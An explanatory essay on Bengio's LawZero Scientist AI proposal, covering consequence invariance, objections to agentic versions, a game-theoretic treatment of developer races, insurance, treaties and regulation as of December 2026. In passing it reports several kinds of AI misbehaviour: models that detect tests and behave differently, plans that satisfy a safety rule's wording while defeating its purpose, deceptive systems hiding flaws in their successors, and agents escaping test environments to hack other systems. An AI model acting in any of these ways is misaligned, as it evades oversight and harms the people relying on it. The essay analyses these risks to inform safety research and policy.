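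The argument that C is small relies on a rule that the 2026 paper calls consequence invariance: training must never reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero gives the example of a Brazil footballer who forecasts that the team will lose, then plays badly to make the forecast come true. Training that rewarded a predictor for how its forecasts turned out could encourage the same behaviour.

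In the formal version, swapping futures that were equally likely beforehand must make no difference to training. For example, training must not favour a predictor whose answers lead to heads over an otherwise identical one whose answers lead to tails. The authors say this condition is difficult to check from a system's behaviour.

Consequence invariance also conflicts with a common way of improving commercial products. A company might release two versions of a predictor and keep the one whose answers led to more sales. This would violate consequence invariance even if both versions had learned only from past data, because the company would be selecting a predictor for its effects. The company could still adjust the scaffold if it used explicit rules that people could audit.

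The safety argument also requires that developers label the training data to separate verified facts from things people have merely said, and that nobody chose the data to steer the predictor towards harm. A guardrail using the ideal probabilities must also be safe enough over a whole series of answers. The argument doesn't cover misuse, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training scores, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. The theorem is useful because it identifies what would have to be true for training to be safe, but it doesn't yet give a probability that a company could use to decide whether to release a system.

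The guarantee also requires developers to train the predictor from scratch. Fine-tuning, or continuing to train an existing model, could cost much less, but that model would already have learned to imitate people and might have acquired goals through reinforcement learning. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a fine-tuned predictor would lack the guarantee but would "probably" be fine anyway. An early guardrail may well be fine-tuned, in which case its first customers would have to rely on test results, which LawZero does not appear to have published yet.

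### Whether acting brings back an agent's faults

One objection to the agentic version is that a predictor used to choose actions will have the same faults as other agents. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that some risks could return if people ask Scientist AI for plans. Picking the plans most likely to succeed may work much like maximising a reward. If the user's goal is hard to achieve safely, the search for a plan may also find one that follows the wording of the safety rule but defeats its purpose.

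This could happen even if every probability were correct. If the shop's rule only forbids deleting orders, a plan that marks every order as cancelled might get the database running and score well on safety. The mistake would be in the question the shop asked. Considering several readings of the rule would help here, since cancelling an order is plausibly a way of losing it, but it would not help with a harm that none of the readings covered.

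The agentic version could still have an important advantage over ordinary agents, which may learn goals that nobody chose. In the design that Bengio and colleagues outline, any goals are in the scaffold, where people can read and change them. This makes a bad goal easier to correct than if it were hidden in a network.

Joint training makes this advantage less certain, because developers would also train part of the network to choose actions. Bengio says they can do this with recorded experience instead of reinforcement learning. But he and his colleagues warn that training the predictor on the results of its own actions would reintroduce the pressure their design is meant to remove. If agents trained that way proved more capable, developers would be tempted to train Scientist AI the same way. The objection is therefore strongest against an agentic version that has to catch up with its rivals.

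### Whether ordinary agents could become safe enough

Companies might also make ordinary agents reliable enough that few customers want Scientist AI in any form. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody, including him, can guarantee that current methods will fail. He compared them to a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse keeps growing, and noted that some advanced models recognise tests and behave differently during them.

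Wiblin explained why many safety researchers work on current methods. If simple fixes can reduce the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, they remove 40 percentage points of risk, and removing the remaining 10 would be only a quarter as valuable. Bengio replied that people should pursue both approaches and that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable to him.

Customers may consider an agent safe enough much sooner than Bengio would. A shop might use an agent that ruins one job in 1,000, because the shop can repair the damage or buy insurance. An agent could meet that standard and still have a small chance of doing something catastrophic, which ordinary testing would not rule out. If an agent behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This assumes that the agent behaves the same way when nobody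 is testing it.

Demand for a guardrail might not grow with the number of agents. More agents would give a guardrail more to check, but if everyday failures became rare, the agents' owners would have less reason to pay for one, even if the risk of a catastrophe remained.

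## Competition between developers and what regulation could change

A company could agree that Scientist AI is safer and still build agents. If it stopped building them while its rivals continued, it would lose customers and the world would still have agents.

Bengio and colleagues accept most of this argument. In their 2025 paper, they argue that competition between companies and between countries favors more agentic, and therefore more dangerous, systems. They cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, far more than companies have invested in building it. They compare the race to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union both risked nuclear war to gain an advantage. In their view, only global coordination can resolve such races.

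### Why companies keep to the current method

Bengio told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that each company's behaviour makes sense from its own point of view, because a company that refused to release a dangerous model would drop out of the race and become irrelevant. Wiblin thought Anthropic took much the same view, believing that what it expects to do should probably be illegal but that others would do it more dangerously. Bengio agreed with that reading.

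Bengio thinks these companies could afford to try his method, but are so worried about falling behind that they concentrate on small improvements to the current one. Wiblin gave the example of a leading company that moves 20% of its staff to Scientist AI. If the method failed, the company would fall behind its main competitor. A company that was already losing would risk less, and might overtake the others if the method worked. Bengio called this plausible, but neither named a company that might try it.

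### What LawZero can afford

LawZero can't afford to build a full-scale system itself. It had raised US$30 million when it launched in June 2025, and a later grant took the total above US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. Bengio still put its philanthropic funding at about $35 million in April 2026, but said he was negotiating with governments for much more.

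Two of those governments, Canada and Germany, have since agreed to fund LawZero. In February 2026, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation. That September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from the two countries. Canada is providing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (Yoon, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reported that the money will pay for a Berlin office and computing power in Canada.

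Wiblin described LawZero's competitors as organisations with $100 billion, and C$300 million is less than 0.3% of that. Bengio thinks that hundreds of millions are enough to show that the method works, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. He hopes a successful demonstration will persuade companies to provide the rest.

*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and that its immediate goal was to build a guardrail for existing models. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that the staff would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. LawZero can therefore succeed without winning the market, but only if it changes what other developers do.

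### A game with two developers

A simple game shows what would have to change. Suppose developers A and B each choose between Scientist AI and agents. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B chooses Scientist AI | B builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Scientist AI | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A builds agents | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Developer A does better by building agents whatever developer B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B chooses Scientist AI, and 1 instead of 0 if B builds agents. B is in the same position, so both build agents and get 1, although each would get 3 if both chose Scientist AI. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

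Now suppose governments fine anyone who builds agents. A fine above 2 makes Scientist AI the better choice whatever the other developer does, because the payoff for being the only one to build agents then falls below 3. With a fine of 1.5, each developer would avoid agents if the other built them, but would build them if the other didn't, since 5 − 1.5 is 3.5, which is still more than 3. One of them would probably do so, and Bengio fears that a single uncontrolled agent could cause a catastrophe.

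Improving Scientist AI would lower the fine needed to deter developers from building agents. Suppose it improves until a developer that builds agents alone gets only 3.5 points and its rival gets 0.5. Without a fine, both developers would still build agents, because each gets half a point more by doing so, whatever the other does. Any fine above 0.5 points would deter them.

Bengio's main reply to the race argument, as he told 80,000 Hours, is that governments would find it much easier to regulate if developers had a demonstrably safe way to build competent AI. He said governments would still have to regulate because some companies would do the wrong thing anyway.

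A country would also lose less by acting first. If only A's government imposes a large enough fine, A switches to Scientist AI and B keeps building agents. A's payoff then falls from 1 to 0.5 with the better technology, rather than from 1 to 0 as in the original game.

If Scientist AI proved more capable than ordinary models, as Bengio expects, a fine might be unnecessary. The only developer building agents might then get a payoff of 2.5 and its rival 1.5, so both would choose Scientist AI out of self-interest. A fine would matter only for people with unusual aims, such as those who want machines to replace humanity.

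The game assumes that both developers think a world full of agents would be worse for them than one without any. If each valued a world full of agents at 4 instead of 1, they would have no reason to want an agreement, even if they trusted each other completely. Bengio and colleagues say that some people dismiss the risks in this way, and they suspect that money, ambition or the wish to think well of oneself plays a part. Bengio therefore wants companies to run experiments that would convince the public that AI systems can have goals nobody chose. He expects public concern to pressure companies and governments.

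### Bengio's proposals for regulation

Bengio called for regulation alongside technical work in his April 2025 talk. That October, he said companies should have to be open about what their systems can do and the risks they pose (Hemmadi, 2025, *Bengio says Canada can't go it alone*). In November, he told a London audience that governments should also require developers to be open about how they manage risk, and give them incentives to take it seriously (Hersey, 2025, *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says*). Such rules would help the public and regulators judge agents, but would not by themselves make agents less profitable.

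Liability insurance could give developers a financial reason to add guardrails. Bengio (2025) supported liability insurance for AI developers in a social media post linking to a Financial Times article about his call for compulsory "nuclear-style" insurance. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. An insurer would need to charge at least $10 million a year to cover the expected loss. If a guardrail cut the chance to 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would fall to $1 million a year, so the developer could save money if the guardrail cost less than $9 million a year.

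Insurers would first have to believe that the guardrail worked. Patriquin reports that major insurers have been reluctant to cover losses from AI at all, so compulsory insurance might keep some agents off the market until someone could estimate their risks. Insurance is also poorly suited to the disasters that worry Bengio most. No insurer could pay for the loss of civilisation, and a company that expected a much smaller disaster to bankrupt it might not care how much worse a disaster could get.

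Bengio also wants governments to require developers to show that their systems are safe, to a standard that independent scientists accept. Andrew Nathaniel Forde, who leads AI research at KPMG Canada, told Patriquin that people trust bridges because engineers approve the plans and inspectors check the work, and that AI has no equivalent yet. A strict safety requirement could favour Scientist AI over ordinary agents, but LawZero couldn't yet meet it either, because it has a theorem but no tested full-scale system.

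Bengio's most urgent request to companies is to stop using untrusted AI systems to design the next generation. A deceptive system could hide flaws in its successor that people would struggle to find. He also wants policymakers to treat this use of AI as a high-priority concern.

### A treaty between a coalition of countries

National rules would not end the race between countries, so Bengio also proposes a treaty. In its simplest form, it would commit the countries that sign to develop advanced AI safely, not use it to dominate others, and share its benefits. He would start with a group of democracies and eventually include the whole world.

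Sharing the benefits could be as effective as a fine. If A and B had to divide their total payoff equally, a lone agent-builder would get 2.5 instead of 5, less than the 3 it would get if both chose Scientist AI. If B built agents, A would get 2.5 by choosing Scientist AI and only 1 by building agents too. Both would therefore choose Scientist AI. But a country that broke the agreement and won the race would have little reason to share, so the others would need a way to enforce sharing.

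Bengio wants the coalition to fund advanced AI as well as regulate it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes a similar proposal for countries outside the United States and China, citing the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Bengio thinks such a coalition might overtake the leading companies by using a different method. Even if it didn't, he argues, its members could use safer AI to bargain with the United States and China. But those two countries might respond by speeding up their own AI development.

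A coalition without the United States and China would have little direct control over the leading developers. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes the objection that nothing would happen if Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called for a pause. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but let people keep using today's safe applications. This would cover the countries that matter most, but the limit on scale could also stop developers from training a very large Scientist AI.

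Any treaty would need inspectors who could catch cheating. If they caught only a quarter of violations, the fine in the original game would have to be above 8 to have the same effect as a certain fine of 2. With the better technology, the fine would have to be above 2. Bengio, like Scher and colleagues, regards verification as essential because the parties don't trust each other. He thinks changes to software or computer chips could make verification reliable, but says this needs much more research.

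A ban on agents would be harder to enforce than a limit on computing power. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but to tell whether a model was an agent, they would need to see how the developer trained it. Even then, the developer could later add a few lines of software that use a predictor to choose actions, as Raymond D's chess example showed. A treaty would therefore have to cover how developers use their models as well as how they train them.

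A successful coalition could become dangerous in other ways. Wiblin suggested that 10 or 20 governments might use their AI to oppress the rest of the world, that one member might seize control, or that leaders might turn the AI against their own people. Unlike a private company, governments also have armies. Bengio replied that a group of about ten governments could resist a bad member, especially if they began as democracies with clear commitments, but he did not claim that this would guarantee safety.

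Bengio now thinks a dictatorship built on AI is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control. Scientist AI would not prevent such a dictatorship by itself, since an honest and reliable system could be very useful to a dictator. The treaty's ban on domination is therefore as important to his plan as its safety rules.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). These powers apply to predictors as well as agents, but providers don't have to use a guardrail from an independent supplier under them.

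European rules could still make agents less attractive to developers. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. A penalty for such an escape would affect companies that develop agents, but not those whose systems only answer questions. However, a company with $100 billion in turnover would pay at most $3 billion, which might be much less than its agents earn. Losing access to the European market could matter more than the fine.

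In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. The forced withdrawal shows that a government can stop a leading company quickly, which weakens the claim that no law will restrain developers. But as far as anyone outside the government can tell, the framework neither favours non-agentic systems nor requires independent guardrails. In early November, officials were still refusing to release information about it, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information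 on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

A much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, was introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 but has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026). A ban on superintelligence would stop the agents Bengio fears most, but it could also stop a superintelligent Scientist AI. Developers could not comply with the bill by adding guardrails.

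Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This is close to Bengio's request that companies not let untrusted systems design their successors. But unless the law exempted trustworthy systems, it could also prohibit using Scientist AI to help design safer superintelligence.

The United States and China have made less definite commitments. In September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). After the two presidents met in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while China's account called for AI to remain under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Trump gave no details, and he meant political limits, not software that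 checks an agent's actions. Keeping AI under human control could favour systems that leave decisions to people, but neither country has promised to use such systems.

None of these measures yet penalizes agents in the way the two-developer game requires. But the European and American actions show that governments are willing to restrict AI companies, so the claim that no law will ever stop them looks too strong.

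### Whether Scientist AI would arrive in time

Scientist AI could also be safe and competitive but arrive too late. Goldman (2026) reported in January that Bengio's research had changed his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". But LawZero didn't release its formal safety case until that July, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), and Bengio has said that the agentic version may take years. Wiblin worried that the leading companies were moving so fast they might not notice good experimental results. Bengio shared the concern and said the best he could do was provide enough evidence to get their attention.

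Because time is short, Bengio proposes releasing an early guardrail first. If companies added it to their existing monitors, it might reduce the risk enough to allow time for the more ambitious version.

Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that someone builds an agent too powerful for later safeguards to control. A guardrail that takes one year to build has an 80% chance of being ready first, while an agentic Scientist AI that takes four years has only a 41% chance. If regulation halved the yearly risk to 10%, the four-year project's chance would rise to 66%. A law that slowed the most dangerous work on agents could therefore help Scientist AI even if it had no provisions about it.
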